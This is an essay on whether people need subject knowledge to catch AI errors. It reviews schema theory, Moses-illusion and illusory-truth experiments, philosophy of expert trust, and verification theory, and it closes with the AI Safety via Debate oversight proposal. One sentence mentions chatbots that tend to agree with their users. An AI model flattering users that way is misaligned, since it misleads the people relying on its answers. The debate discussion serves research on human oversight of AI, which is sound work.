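# Whether people need knowledge of their own to evaluate and correct AI output

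## The claim and where it comes from

People who use AI for writing, calculation, programming or medical questions have to decide whether to accept the output, correct it, ask again or throw it away. Some psychologists and educators think that people can do this well only if they already know the subject. On this view, someone who knows no pharmacology cannot tell a sound answer about drug doses from an unsound one, because both may read equally well. The question matters to schools, which have to decide what pupils should still learn by heart, and to anyone who relies on human reviewers to catch AI mistakes.

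Oakley, Johnston and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Memory Paradox* that "effective human-AI interaction depends on strong internal models", which enable users to "evaluate, refine, and guide AI output". The five authors include Barbara Oakley, who teaches courses on how to learn, and Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute. The paper circulated as a preprint in 2025. Oakley (2026) announced in *The Science of Learning*, the 27 May issue of her newsletter, that Springer had just published it as a chapter of *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*.

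Most of the chapter is about teaching. Oakley and colleagues want schools to bring back explicit instruction and a good deal of memorisation, and they present the claim about AI as one more reason to do so. They also link the recent fall in IQ scores in rich countries to changes in schooling and the use of digital tools. They put this thesis first in another abstract of the chapter, but it has no direct bearing on who catches an AI's errors.

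### The basic terms

An internal model, or schema (plural schemata), is organised knowledge of a subject that a person holds in memory and that produces expectations about what a right answer looks like. Oakley and colleagues contrast a schema with a "pointer", which is only the memory that one could look something up somewhere. A student who remembers that a chatbot can explain photosynthesis has a pointer, but it gives her no idea what the explanation should contain, so nothing in a bad one will surprise her. Oakley and colleagues call the mismatch between what a person expected and what appeared a prediction error, and they think people notice errors through this mismatch.

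Subject knowledge is what the user knows about the topic, such as medicine or arithmetic. Tool knowledge is what the user knows about the AI system, especially where it tends to fail. People can have either without the other. A programmer who has never studied law may know that chatbots sometimes invent court cases and so look up every case cited in a legal memo, while an experienced lawyer who doesn't know this may trust the citations. Oakley and colleagues write almost entirely about subject knowledge.

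Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to an external aid, such as a calendar or calculator. Oakley and colleagues think that experts can safely offload details, and that the harm comes when offloading replaces learning the material in the first place.

Deference means adopting the AI's answer in place of one's own judgement. This can be sensible, for instance when the AI is right more often than the user. Automation bias is the narrower tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available information shows that the advice is wrong. Fluency is how smoothly and confidently a text reads, whether or not it is true. Fluency makes deference easy because a wrong answer may lack the usual signs that a writer doesn't know the subject, such as hesitation and clumsy terms.

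Experimenters often insert mistakes, called planted errors, into a tool's output to find out who notices them. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that a person flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the person wrongly flags. Either rate can be misleading without the other. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. One reader flags 16 of the wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones, for a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Another reader flags 16 of the wrong answers and 64 of the right ones, so both her rates are 80%. She is as likely to flag a right answer as a wrong one, which means she cannot tell them apart.

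### From schemata to "look it up"

Oakley and colleagues trace the word "schema" to Immanuel Kant and then to the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who described how children fit new things into their existing mental structures and change those structures when something doesn't fit. For example, a child can classify penguins as birds, but then has to give up the belief that all birds fly.

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett developed the version of the schema idea that most influenced later psychology. In 1932 he defined a schema as "an active organization of past reactions, or of past experiences". When people in his experiments recalled figures, pictures and stories, many of their mistakes made the material more regular and conventional. According to Brewer and Nakamura's *The Nature and Functions of Schemas* (1984), Bartlett took these mistakes as a sign that people actively relate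 new material to old knowledge. American psychologists mostly ignored him until 1975, when several researchers revived the idea.

One of them, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, described a structure with slots, each of which accepts only certain kinds of content and holds a default value until better information replaces it. A person's schema for a room has a slot for the ceiling, so a room without a ceiling is surprising. David Rumelhart, a cognitive scientist, worked out how schemata nest (an office building contains offices, and an office contains a typewriter) and what happens when a reader applies them to a text. Readers who find no schema that fits don't understand the text, while those who find one the author didn't intend misunderstand it, quite possibly without noticing.

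The claim about AI has roots in schema theory, but the theory supports it only in part. Default values make people surprised when something is plainly off, but they also lead people to fill in details that were never there. Brewer and Nakamura cite a 1981 experiment by Brewer and Treyens in which people who had been in an office recalled books or filing cabinets that it did not contain. Similarly, a specialist reading an AI's summary might supply a missing qualification from memory and never notice that the summary lacks it. Schema theory therefore gives reason to expect that knowledge exposes some errors and hides others, but it does not establish which effect is larger.

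The claim comes more directly from an argument about schools. In *'You Can Always Look It Up' ... Or Can You?*, E. D. Hirsch (2000) attacked the idea that pupils need few facts because they can look them up. Hirsch founded the Core Knowledge Foundation, which promotes a fact-rich curriculum, so he was arguing for his own programme. He argued that looking things up already takes knowledge, and he drew on several lines of research.

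George Miller and Patricia Gildea had studied children who looked up unfamiliar words in a dictionary. The children often lost track of the original sentence while they searched, and they misapplied what they found. One wrote "Mrs. Morrow stimulated the soup", meaning she stirred it. Studies of experts and novices also suggested that looking things up helps less when the reader knows little about the subject. According to the work Hirsch cites, people can take in only three or four new items before they start to lose them. An expert who reads an encyclopedia entry already knows most of it and can focus on the one or two new points, while nearly everything is new to a novice. Hirsch's example is an entry on planets that mentions asteroids, comets and "other members of the solar system". A reader who doesn't know what a planet is probably won't know what those are either. Hirsch also cites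 vocabulary specialists' estimate that a reader needs to know about 95% of the words in a passage to understand it.

Based on the texts themselves, I think less of this carries over to AI than Oakley and colleagues suggest.

Hirsch was writing about accurate sources that readers fail to understand, as the children did with the dictionary entry. His article mentions judging a source only once, when he warns that people who know little will face information they are "unable to sort, evaluate, or absorb". A chatbot also removes some of the obstacles he described, since it can explain what an asteroid is and rephrase an entry until the reader knows all the words. The reader still has to judge whether the explanation is true, and Hirsch's evidence does not address that.

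### Four versions of the claim

Oakley and colleagues write that good use of AI "depends on" internal models, which could mean several things. One of their headings includes the phrase "the necessity of internal knowledge". Later they write that people with well-developed schemas "can use these tools effectively", which comes close to saying that such knowledge is enough. They write only that learners without it "may readily accept" wrong output, which describes a tendency. Evidence for one of these claims may not bear on the others.

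If subject knowledge helps people evaluate AI output, those who know more about a subject should catch more of an AI's errors in it than those who know less, without flagging more of the right answers. Equal detection rates would count against the claim. So would a rise in detection matched by an equal rise in false alarms, since that would only show that people who know more are more suspicious. Comparing existing experts with novices is a rough test, because the two groups also differ in age, general ability and interest. Oakley and colleagues, for example, describe the knowledgeable users as "often those educated before AI became ubiquitous", so the comparison would partly be between older and younger people. A cleaner test would be to teach the subject to a randomly chosen half of the participants and then show everyone the same answers.

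**Subject knowledge is necessary.** This far stronger claim would be false as a general rule if people with little subject knowledge could reliably catch errors about as well as knowledgeable people by other means, such as running the program, looking up the source, asking a second AI system or relying on tool knowledge. Oakley and colleagues give the example of a nurse who never learned her multiplication tables. She types a wrong number into a calculator and does not notice that the resulting dose is ten times too large. Knowing the tables might save the patient, but so might a label with the maximum dose on it or a pump that refuses the order. A narrower claim is that people need subject knowledge when no other check is available, or for certain kinds of error. That is reasonable, but researchers would have to test it one aid and one kind of error at a time. Repeated failures by novices,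 using aids that work for knowledgeable users, would support it.

**Subject knowledge is sufficient.** Few people would defend this claim explicitly, but an institution relies on something like it whenever it names a qualified reviewer as its safeguard. When a professional answers a question correctly alone, then switches to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's advice, that counts against the claim, because her knowledge did not prevent the error. It would count in favour if professionals kept nearly all of their correct answers despite bad advice.

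**Using AI early keeps people from acquiring the knowledge.** To test this, researchers can randomly assign learners to study with or without AI and later examine both groups without it. Worse results in the AI group would support the claim. It doesn't hold for all uses of AI, however. Oakley and colleagues themselves report that students in Ghana who used an AI mathematics tutor for an hour a week improved substantially compared with a control group. They attribute this to the tutor's design, which offered practice and hints instead of bare answers. The claim could still hold for AI that does the work before the learner has tried. Even then, using AI early would make people worse at catching errors only if subject knowledge helps them do so.

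Evaluating, refining and guiding AI output are separate activities. Someone might need far more knowledge to judge a contract than to ask for one. Detection and false-alarm rates measure evaluation. Measuring refinement requires comparing the user's corrected version with the raw output, and measuring guidance requires comparing the quality of what different users get from the same system.

### The missing evidence

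The chapter's most important passage about AI is in section 8.1, near the end. Oakley and colleagues write there that a solid knowledge base allows people to evaluate AI output critically, refine their prompts, integrate suggestions and "detect inaccuracies". They add that learners without one risk "mistaking AI fluency for their own". They cite no study for either statement.

None of the studies cited before and after the passage is described as testing whether people notice a wrong answer from an AI. Fan and colleagues looked at the quality of students' essays and what the students knew afterwards. Kosmyna and colleagues measured brain connectivity and how well writers recalled their own text. Bastani and colleagues looked at exam results once the AI was taken away, and Yang and colleagues studied learning outcomes and self-confidence among programming students. Lee and colleagues surveyed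 knowledge workers about their own critical thinking.

Most of this evidence therefore bears on whether people acquire knowledge when they use AI. Applying it to error detection requires inferring that people who learned less will have weaker expectations and so notice fewer mistakes. That inference is plausible, and a statement can be true without a citation. But it is most plausible for the modest claim that knowledge helps, which is easy to confuse with the stronger claim that knowledge is necessary.

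The question had not been settled elsewhere either when the chapter came out. In February 2026, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues wrote in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* that researchers still did not understand which errors experts catch in practice and which they miss. To find out, experimenters need a mix of answers they know to be right or wrong, and a separate measure of what each participant knows about the subject. To test whether that knowledge is necessary, they must also let the less knowledgeable participants use any other checks they would have in real life.

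## Theory for the claim: how stored knowledge reveals an error

Oakley and colleagues cite no study of people catching an AI's mistakes, but earlier in the chapter they use a calculator example to explain how knowledge could expose one. They say that someone who types 5 × 10, expects 50 and sees 500 immediately senses that something is wrong.

A person who knows arithmetic can use that knowledge to predict a calculator's answer and compare the display with the prediction. A mismatch causes surprise, which prompts a check, such as typing the numbers again. An error can get through if any of these steps fails. Oakley and colleagues focus on the prediction. They argue that students who have always relied on calculators don't predict the answer to 5 × 10, so they have no expectation for the display to contradict. Experimenters have tested the theory with calculators programmed to give wrong answers,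 but it has to cover much more than arithmetic.

Nobody has memorised the right answer to every question about tenancy law in the way that most adults have memorised the answer to 5 × 10. Schema theory suggests how stored knowledge could still help with unfamiliar questions. Bartlett, as Brewer and Nakamura explain, thought that schemata could deal with an indefinite number of new cases, just as a skilled tennis player can return a ball from a spot where she has never met one before. A housing lawyer could likewise have expectations about a dispute she has never come across. Bartlett also thought that schemata work outside awareness. If so, a reader may feel that something is wrong with a passage before she can say why.

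In the chapter's example of the nurse who mistypes a dose, the calculator multiplies correctly, so she needs an idea of the right dose from somewhere else to notice the tenfold overdose. Suppose a doctor prescribes 0.5 mg of a drug per kilogram for a child who weighs 30 kg. The right dose is 15 mg, but the nurse types 5 instead of 0.5 and gets 150 mg. She would expect about 15 mg if she can halve 30 in her head, or, without doing any arithmetic, if she has often given this drug to children of that size. Either kind of knowledge would expose the mistake, so the example doesn't show that she needs her multiplication tables in particular.

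### How large an error has to be

A made-up example illustrates which errors this mechanism would catch. Suppose a nurse suspects an error when the displayed dose differs from the dose she expects by more than twice the imprecision of her expectation. An experienced nurse who expects 15 mg, give or take 2 mg, would question any dose more than 4 mg away from 15 mg. She would catch 150 mg but accept 18 mg. A novice with no expectation would catch neither. The table adds a nurse who has only a rough idea of the dose and one who remembers it wrongly.

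| Who is checking | Expected dose | Alarm sounds beyond a difference of | 15 mg (right) | 18 mg | 30 mg | 150 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced nurse | 15 ± 2 mg | 4 mg | passes | passes | alarm | alarm |
| Nurse with a rough idea | 15 ± 10 mg | 20 mg | passes | passes | passes | alarm |
| Nurse who misremembers | 150 ± 20 mg | 40 mg | alarm | alarm | alarm | passes |
| Novice | none | none | passes | passes | passes | passes |

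A rough idea of the right dose is enough to catch the tenfold error. The experienced nurse's greater precision helps only with errors of between 4 and 20 mg, such as the double dose of 30 mg. The nurse who misremembers does worse than the novice in one respect, since she objects to the right dose. Professionals who reject correct advice may be making the same kind of mistake.

The experienced nurse could catch the 18 mg dose by lowering her alarm threshold to one times the imprecision, so that she questions any dose more than 2 mg from her expectation. But if the correct doses for her patients follow a bell curve around her expectation, with a standard deviation of 2 mg, she would then question about 32% of the correct doses, compared with about 5% before. To catch small errors without so many false alarms, she needs a more precise expectation, for example by taking each child's exact weight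 into account.

Knowledge therefore protects people better against gross errors than against plausible ones. This is a problem for the argument about AI, because Oakley and colleagues worry mainly about "plausible-sounding output". The calculator in their example is wrong by a factor of ten, which most people who know any arithmetic would notice. It is much harder to notice when a chatbot gives a date three years off or names a similar drug. An expert is better at catching such errors only if her expectations are precise enough to exclude the wrong answer.

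### Attention for checking

Oakley and colleagues also make an argument based on working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and work on at once. Basics that someone has practised until they are automatic take up little of it, so a physics student who does algebra without effort can think about the physics. The same might be true of checking AI output. A bookkeeper who is still puzzling over what "depreciation" means probably won't get as far as asking whether the depreciation figure in an AI-written report makes sense.

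Experiments suggest that attention helps people find errors, which supports part of this argument. *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025) cites earlier studies in which people had to notice a wrong word in a question. Participants missed more of these errors when a second task took some of their attention, and people with larger working memories noticed more. But these studies did not vary how automatic anyone's knowledge was, so they don't show whether knowing the basics automatically frees attention, or whether people would use that attention to check a report rather than just read it faster.

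### Three ways a schema can fail

Schema theory, as Oakley and colleagues summarise it, gives three reasons why people fail to understand or recall something. They may have no suitable schema, they may have one that nothing in the situation activates, or they may apply one that fits the material but is the wrong one. Oakley and colleagues use these reasons to explain why knowledge that people could look up often doesn't help them with a new problem. The reasons also apply to checking AI output, though only the first is a lack of knowledge.

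If a chatbot reports that 70% of patients in a drug trial got better, a reader who has never heard of a control group won't ask how many would have got better without the drug. She has no schema for a trial, and teaching her about trials would probably help.

Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot to make a letter to a patient sound friendlier, and the new version changes "one tablet twice a day" to "two tablets twice a day". The doctor knows the right dose, but she may miss the change because she is reading for tone and little in the task brings pharmacology to mind. More medical training would do little to help her notice it, but a reminder to check every number might help.

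The wrong schema can make an error more convincing. In English law a simple promise is generally binding only if the other side gives something in return, while Scots law has no such requirement. If an English solicitor asks a chatbot about a Scottish contract and it gives the English rule, the answer matches what she expects, so she is not surprised. Someone who knew no law would not be surprised either, but might be more inclined to ask a Scottish lawyer.

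These examples are easy to invent, which is a weakness of the theory. Thorndyke and Yekovich (1979), in *A critique of schemata as a theory of human story memory*, called schema theory "ill-constrained" because it barely specifies the processes involved and can accommodate many results after the fact. It can explain why a specialist caught an error (her schema worked) or why she missed it (the schema was inactive or wrong). Only experiments that measure people's knowledge separately from their success at catching errors can test the theory.

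### Knowing the answer and missing the error

Psychologists have run many such experiments, most of them without AI. In the best known, from 1981, Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took aboard the ark. People usually answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. The psychologist Lisa Fazio reports in The Conversation that 80% of participants in the original study missed the error but later correctly named Noah. The experimenters had warned them that some questions would have something wrong with them, and had shown them an example. Psychologists call this failure to use relevant knowledge "knowledge neglect". Shafto and MacKay (2000), in *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, found that people also usually accept a question about what Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon.

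Lack of knowledge explains very little of the illusion. In an experiment by Speckmann and Unkelbach that Beucler and colleagues describe, people fell for it in 54% of trials. When the researchers excluded trials in which the participant turned out not to know the fact, the figure was still 52%.

As the nurse example suggests, larger errors are easier to spot. People are much more likely to object if the question is about Nixon's ark. But the nurse passed 18 mg because her expectation was imprecise, whereas people know exactly who built the ark. The imprecision seems to be in how they compare the question with what they know. Park and Reder proposed in 2004 that readers check only whether a sentence roughly matches what they remember, and look no closer if the overlap is large enough. Moses and Noah are both male leaders in the Bible, so readers don't notice the wrong name. None of the three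 schema failures describes this well, since people who answer "two" have evidently recalled the right story.

If Park and Reder are right, people who know a subject precisely may still check an answer imprecisely. A pharmacist who would never confuse two drugs from the same family in an exam could miss the error when an AI answer names the wrong one.

Beucler and colleagues looked at what happens when people miss such an error. In the first of their three experiments, 100 people answered trivia questions, half of which contained a wrong word. They first answered quickly while a second task took up part of their attention, then gave a final answer with no time limit. Some participants rejected the faulty questions even in the hurried first round. Those who missed the error were still less confident than when they answered sound questions, in both their first and final answers. So the mismatch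 often affected them, but not enough to make them reject the question. People might catch more errors if they treated a slight drop in confidence as a reason to look again, although these experiments did not test that.

Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tested whether greater expertise helps people notice errors. They gave graduate students in biology and history questions from both fields and told them to watch for errors. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners, who were gold prospectors, had searched for oil. Testing each student in both fields largely avoids the problem of comparing experts and novices who differ in age or general ability. The students missed fewer errors in their own field, but they still missed some, even when the experimenters printed the wrong words in bold and underlined them.

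This is good evidence that subject knowledge helps but is not enough. It is much weaker evidence that such knowledge is necessary, because the students could not look anything up.

The frequency of errors also matters. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) found that people caught a larger share of the faulty questions when they were more common. If the same holds for AI output, users will become worse at noticing errors as AI systems make fewer of them, even if they know as much as before. Users might still be better off overall, since there would be fewer errors to catch.

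### Falsehoods that feel familiar

A second line of research examines how knowledge and ease of reading affect people's judgments of truth. People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. They usually attribute it to fluency, meaning that a repeated statement is easier to process and people take this ease as a sign of truth. Most had assumed that knowledge would prevent the effect. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio et al., 2015) tested this assumption. Participants first rated how interesting some statements were, and later judged whether these and some new statements were true. Repetition made people more likely to accept false statements even when they knew the correct facts.

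The researchers had tested each person's knowledge after the repetition, so the repetition might have affected the test results. Fazio therefore measured knowledge beforehand in *Repetition increases Perceived Truth even for Known Falsehoods* (2020), and again found that knowledge gave no protection against the effect of repetition. The effect is modest. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 182 studies, estimated it at 0.37 standard deviations after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects.

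Fazio and colleagues also asked whether people consult their knowledge first or go by fluency first. Let K be the probability that someone retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the probability that fluency leads her to answer "true", and G the probability that she guesses "true" when she has nothing else to go on. The probability that she accepts a false statement is then:

- if knowledge comes first, (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]
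- if fluency comes first, F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Whether knowledge or fluency comes first makes a large difference for people who know a lot. In an invented example, K is 0.9, G is 0.5, and repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.3. If knowledge comes first, the person accepts 5.5% of false statements when they are new and 6.5% when they are repeated. If fluency comes first, the figures are 14.5% and 33.5%. Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted their data better, which counts against the idea that knowledge protects people from a well-written falsehood.

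That result now looks less secure. In *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, Shechter and Klauer (2025) corrected faults in the knowledge-first model that Fazio and colleagues had used, then reanalysed seven existing data sets and found that both models did about equally well. They also noted that Fazio and colleagues had counted a falsehood as "known" even if only 60% of people in a preliminary test answered correctly, which means many participants may not have known the correct answer well.

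Shechter and Klauer then ran two experiments. In the first, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and obvious falsehoods. Repetition had a smaller effect on obvious falsehoods (0.17 standard deviations) than on plausible ones (0.25), and the knowledge-first model fitted the results much better. In the second, 126 students saw a hint before each statement. For example, some read that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not, and then read that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine. Useful hints made the students far better at telling true from false, but did not reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better, although not well. Together, the experiments suggest that people use what they know when it is firm and comes easily to mind, but that repetition still has some influence on their judgments.

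Shechter and Klauer also argue that a true statement helps the reader find the memory that confirms it, because the two are similar. A false statement is less similar to the relevant memory, and the reader must also work out that the two conflict. The individual knowledge tests in the earlier experiments showed people the true and false versions together, which makes the error easier to spot than when the false version appears alone. An AI user usually sees only one answer, so she may fail to object to a false one even though she would have picked the true one from a pair.

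A reader's goal also matters. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing*, showed people statements about products. People who simply read the statements the first time later rated them as truer than new ones, but people who had to judge their truth at first reading did not. A user who reads a chatbot's answer to check it may therefore be less easily misled than one who reads it to use it, whatever either of them knows.

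All of these experiments made statements easier to process by repeating them. Polished AI prose may also be easy to process, and may gain credibility in the same way, but the experiments did not vary how well the statements were written. Expertise gives a reader better grounds for objecting to a passage about her own subject, but it also makes the passage easier to read. If easier reading does add credibility, expertise could make her more likely to believe the passage too.

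### What dopamine can show

Oakley and colleagues support their account of prediction error with neuroscience. They write that dopamine neurons fire rapidly when something good happens unexpectedly and pause when an expected reward doesn't come. Dopamine marks recently active connections between neurons for change, which is how the brain learns from the outcome. Norepinephrine, another chemical messenger, sharpens attention.

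The findings about firing and pausing concern rewards, so they don't directly explain how someone judges a paragraph of text. A false sentence in a chatbot's answer normally brings no reward or loss while someone is reading it. The argument about AI depends on something like the broader claim Oakley and colleagues make, that dopamine neurons respond whenever outcomes "don't align with our internal predictions". But their examples include touching a hot stove and answering flashcard questions, where the learner finds out from the burn or the score that she got something wrong. A reader gets no such signal from a paragraph, so she has to find the error herself before she can learn from it.

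The reward system might work against her. Someone who wants a finished report may find it rewarding to receive one, whether or not it is accurate. This is speculation, but it fits the dopamine findings about as well as the idea that the same system alerts her to a false sentence does.

Dopamine research is more useful for explaining how people learn from known mistakes than how they notice them. The claim that knowledge reveals errors does not depend on this research, because a mismatch with stored knowledge could cause surprise through another brain process. Experiments in which people read false sentences test the claim much more directly. They show that knowledge helps people notice errors, but that people often fail to use it.

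## Theory against the claim: checking a source that knows more than you do

Readers in the experiments on Moses and on repeated falsehoods had only their memories to check a statement against. But people also get good answers from doctors, mechanics and tax advisers whose work they can't check from memory. Philosophers have long asked when such trust is reasonable, and computer scientists have found ways to check some answers without being able to produce them. Both lines of work count against the claim that AI users need subject knowledge, but only under conditions that many everyday uses of AI don't meet.

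### Trust without the evidence

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He thinks such beliefs can be rational. If a patient has good reason to think that her doctor has good reasons for a diagnosis, he argues, then she has good reason to believe it too, even if she could neither collect the evidence herself nor understand it. Hardwig adds that someone who insisted on judging everything for herself would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred.

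Suppose a chatbot answers 95 out of 100 tax questions correctly, and a user would get 60 right on her own. She will get 5 wrong if she always accepts the chatbot's answer, and 40 wrong if she keeps her own answer whenever the two differ. Always deferring is much better for her, even though she then detects none of the chatbot's errors.

However, Hardwig does not think laypeople can catch experts' mistakes. He says they can spot only the more obvious quacks, and that a patient who suspects her doctor of incompetence would generally have to know what doctors know to find out. He therefore largely agrees with Oakley and colleagues about evaluation, but disagrees with anyone who concludes that people shouldn't rely on answers they can't evaluate.

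His argument also requires the chain of trust to end with someone who has the evidence. He describes a physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting data. No author could have done the experiment alone, and many wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number, but for each part of the work, someone on the team did know. When a chatbot gives a new answer, possibly nobody knows how it was reached.

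Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that language models reliably pass on information that people have already justified, but that the models cannot justify it themselves. Hila warns that if reliable answers make people less inclined to understand things, society will have fewer people who can supply the reasons everyone else depends on. Part of this argument is out of date, since AI systems now prove theorems that no person had proved before. But that makes it more important to ask what trust should ultimately rest on, if not a human expert.

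### What a novice can find out about a source

Hardwig says little about how a layperson should choose whom to trust. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, without becoming an expert herself. He listed five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give
- whether other experts agree
- appraisals of the experts by third parties, including credentials
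- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Most of this evidence is about the source rather than the subject. For an AI user, it would largely count as tool knowledge, so it could in principle make up for a lack of subject knowledge.

AI users can get arguments on demand, and can ask a second chatbot to attack what the first one wrote. Goldman accepts that a novice usually can't judge an expert's premises. She may still notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other never manages to, and infer that the first knows more. He warns against reading much into quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing the subject. Chatbots can also reply quickly and smoothly about subjects they don't know.

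Agreement is also easy to come by, but Goldman shows that it can be worth nothing. Let H be the hypothesis that the right answer is "yes". If chatbots A and B both answer "yes", the strength of this evidence is the product of two ratios:

- P(A answers yes | H true) ÷ P(A answers yes | H false)
- P(B answers yes | A answers yes, H true) ÷ P(B answers yes | A answers yes, H false)

If B simply copies A, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, so B's agreement adds nothing. B's agreement also adds nothing if B follows A only 80% of the time, as long as it does so equally often when A is right and when A is wrong.

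Suppose A answers "yes" 90% of the time when "yes" is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. The first ratio is then 3, which raises a user's confidence in "yes" from 50% to 75%. If B is equally accurate and independent of A, a "yes" from B as well would raise her confidence to 90%. But suppose B tends to share A's mistakes, so that after A answers "yes", B also answers "yes" 95% of the time if A is right and 70% of the time if A is wrong. Her confidence should then rise only to about 80%. Chatbots from different companies may have been trained on many of the same texts, and a user can rarely tell how much their errors overlap.

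The nearest thing an AI system has to a credential is a test score or an independent evaluation. A client can infer something about a lawyer's work in general from a law degree, because people who can pass the exams can usually do simpler legal tasks too. It is less clear that an AI system with an excellent exam score will read a particular lease correctly.

Goldman illustrates biased sources with a study of reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. AI users can easily find out which company profits from a chatbot, but this seldom helps them judge an answer about, say, pruning roses. Knowing that some chatbots tend to agree with their users helps more, because a user can then ask a question without revealing which answer she hopes for.

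Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Few people in 2000 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. Similarly, a novice can see whether a repaired air conditioner works. AI users get this kind of evidence when they ask for a spreadsheet formula or a recipe. They get much less of it when they ask for a contract, because years may pass before anyone disputes a clause. By then the AI company will probably have replaced the model that wrote it.

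A track record also gives only an average. If a chatbot has been right 95% of the time, a user has good reason to rely on it, but she still doesn't know which of its next 100 answers to reject. A more detailed record would help her more by showing her which kinds of error to look for. Without one, Goldman's kinds of evidence are better for choosing a source than for catching its individual mistakes.

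### Notebooks and chatbots

Another objection is that it doesn't matter whether the knowledge is in the user's head. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers described two people who want to visit a museum in New York. As *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind* recounts, Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, while Otto, whose memory is impaired, looks the address up in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers think both people believe the museum is on 53rd Street. They defend this with a "parity principle", which *Situated Psychology* quotes in full. Under this principle, something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened inside the head.

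Clark made a similar case for AI in a 2025 article, *Extending Minds with Generative AI*. He argued that people have always built outside tools into their thinking, and that AI continues this practice. If he is right, it is arbitrary for Oakley and colleagues to ask for internal models in particular.

But Otto wrote the address in his notebook, so he had already judged it once, whereas a chatbot may give him an answer he has never seen. *Enacting Media* names reliability, trustworthiness and accessibility as conditions for counting a device as part of someone's mind. Somebody has to decide whether a chatbot meets these conditions, and Otto can't settle that by asking the chatbot. Clark himself wrote that people will have to get better at judging when to trust such tools.

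Otto's notebook is also unlikely to alert him to a mistake. If a guide takes Inga to 42nd Street, the mismatch with her memory should alert her. Otto remembers only what Oakley and colleagues call a pointer, in this case to his notebook, so he will object only if he happens to open it.

These replies show that someone has to judge what comes out of an external store, but not that she needs to know the subject to do it. Some answers can be tested in an easier way.

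### When checking is easier than producing

Suppose someone wants to find two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to 8051. She can try dividing 8051 by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7, until she succeeds on the 23rd attempt with 83, which goes in exactly 97 times. If a chatbot gives her 83 × 97, she can check it with a single multiplication: 83 × 100 is 8300, and subtracting 83 × 3, or 249, leaves 8051. She doesn't need to know what a prime number is or how the chatbot found the answer. Checking saves even more work with longer numbers, because the known ways of searching for factors slow down much faster than multiplication does.

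NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. One such problem is whether a school can fit its exams into a week without clashes. Finding a timetable may take a very long time, but a secretary can check a proposed one by looking for pupils who have two exams at once.

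Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems have no quick solution, although nobody has proved it. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how long such problems must take to solve, is false. So the gap in difficulty between finding an answer and checking one may be smaller than many experts had thought, but it could still be very large.

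The secretary can check a timetable without knowing how to make one because she can say exactly what counts as a clash and look for clashes. If the chatbot tells her that no timetable without clashes exists, she has no equally simple way to check. A timetable that passes her test may also still be a bad one. It might give one pupil four exams in a day, which an experienced teacher would have thought to rule out. The teacher's knowledge helps in deciding what to check for, even if a computer then does the checking.

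Interactive proofs let people check some claims that no short piece of evidence can establish. In a well-known example, a colour-blind man's friend tells him that two balls are different colours, but they look the same to him. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. So 20 correct answers should convince him that she can tell the balls apart, although he still can't.

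This works only if the friend can't see the coin or the swap, and if the balls don't differ in some other way, such as a scratch. In the mathematical version, called an interactive proof, a checker with limited computing time puts random questions to a "prover" with unlimited computing power. The computer scientist Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that such a checker can verify the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation took. But the problem has to have a precise mathematical form, and the question of whether a reference letter is fair doesn't have one.

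### Two AIs and a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). They proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge who knows less than either.

Suppose one AI system reports that 1,024 invoices add up to £600,000, and a second disputes this. The first gives a separate total for each half of the pile. The judge checks that the two totals add up to £600,000, and the second system picks the half it considers wrong. They then split that half in the same way. After ten rounds one invoice is left, and the judge reads it, having done only ten additions. If the original total was wrong, the total for at least one half must be wrong at every stage, so a capable opponent can always follow the error down to a single invoice.

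Irving and his co-authors showed that, if both sides of a debate argue perfectly, a judge who can only make quick checks could in theory settle the same very large class of problems as in Shamir's result. If a single AI system gave her evidence instead, she could settle only NP problems.

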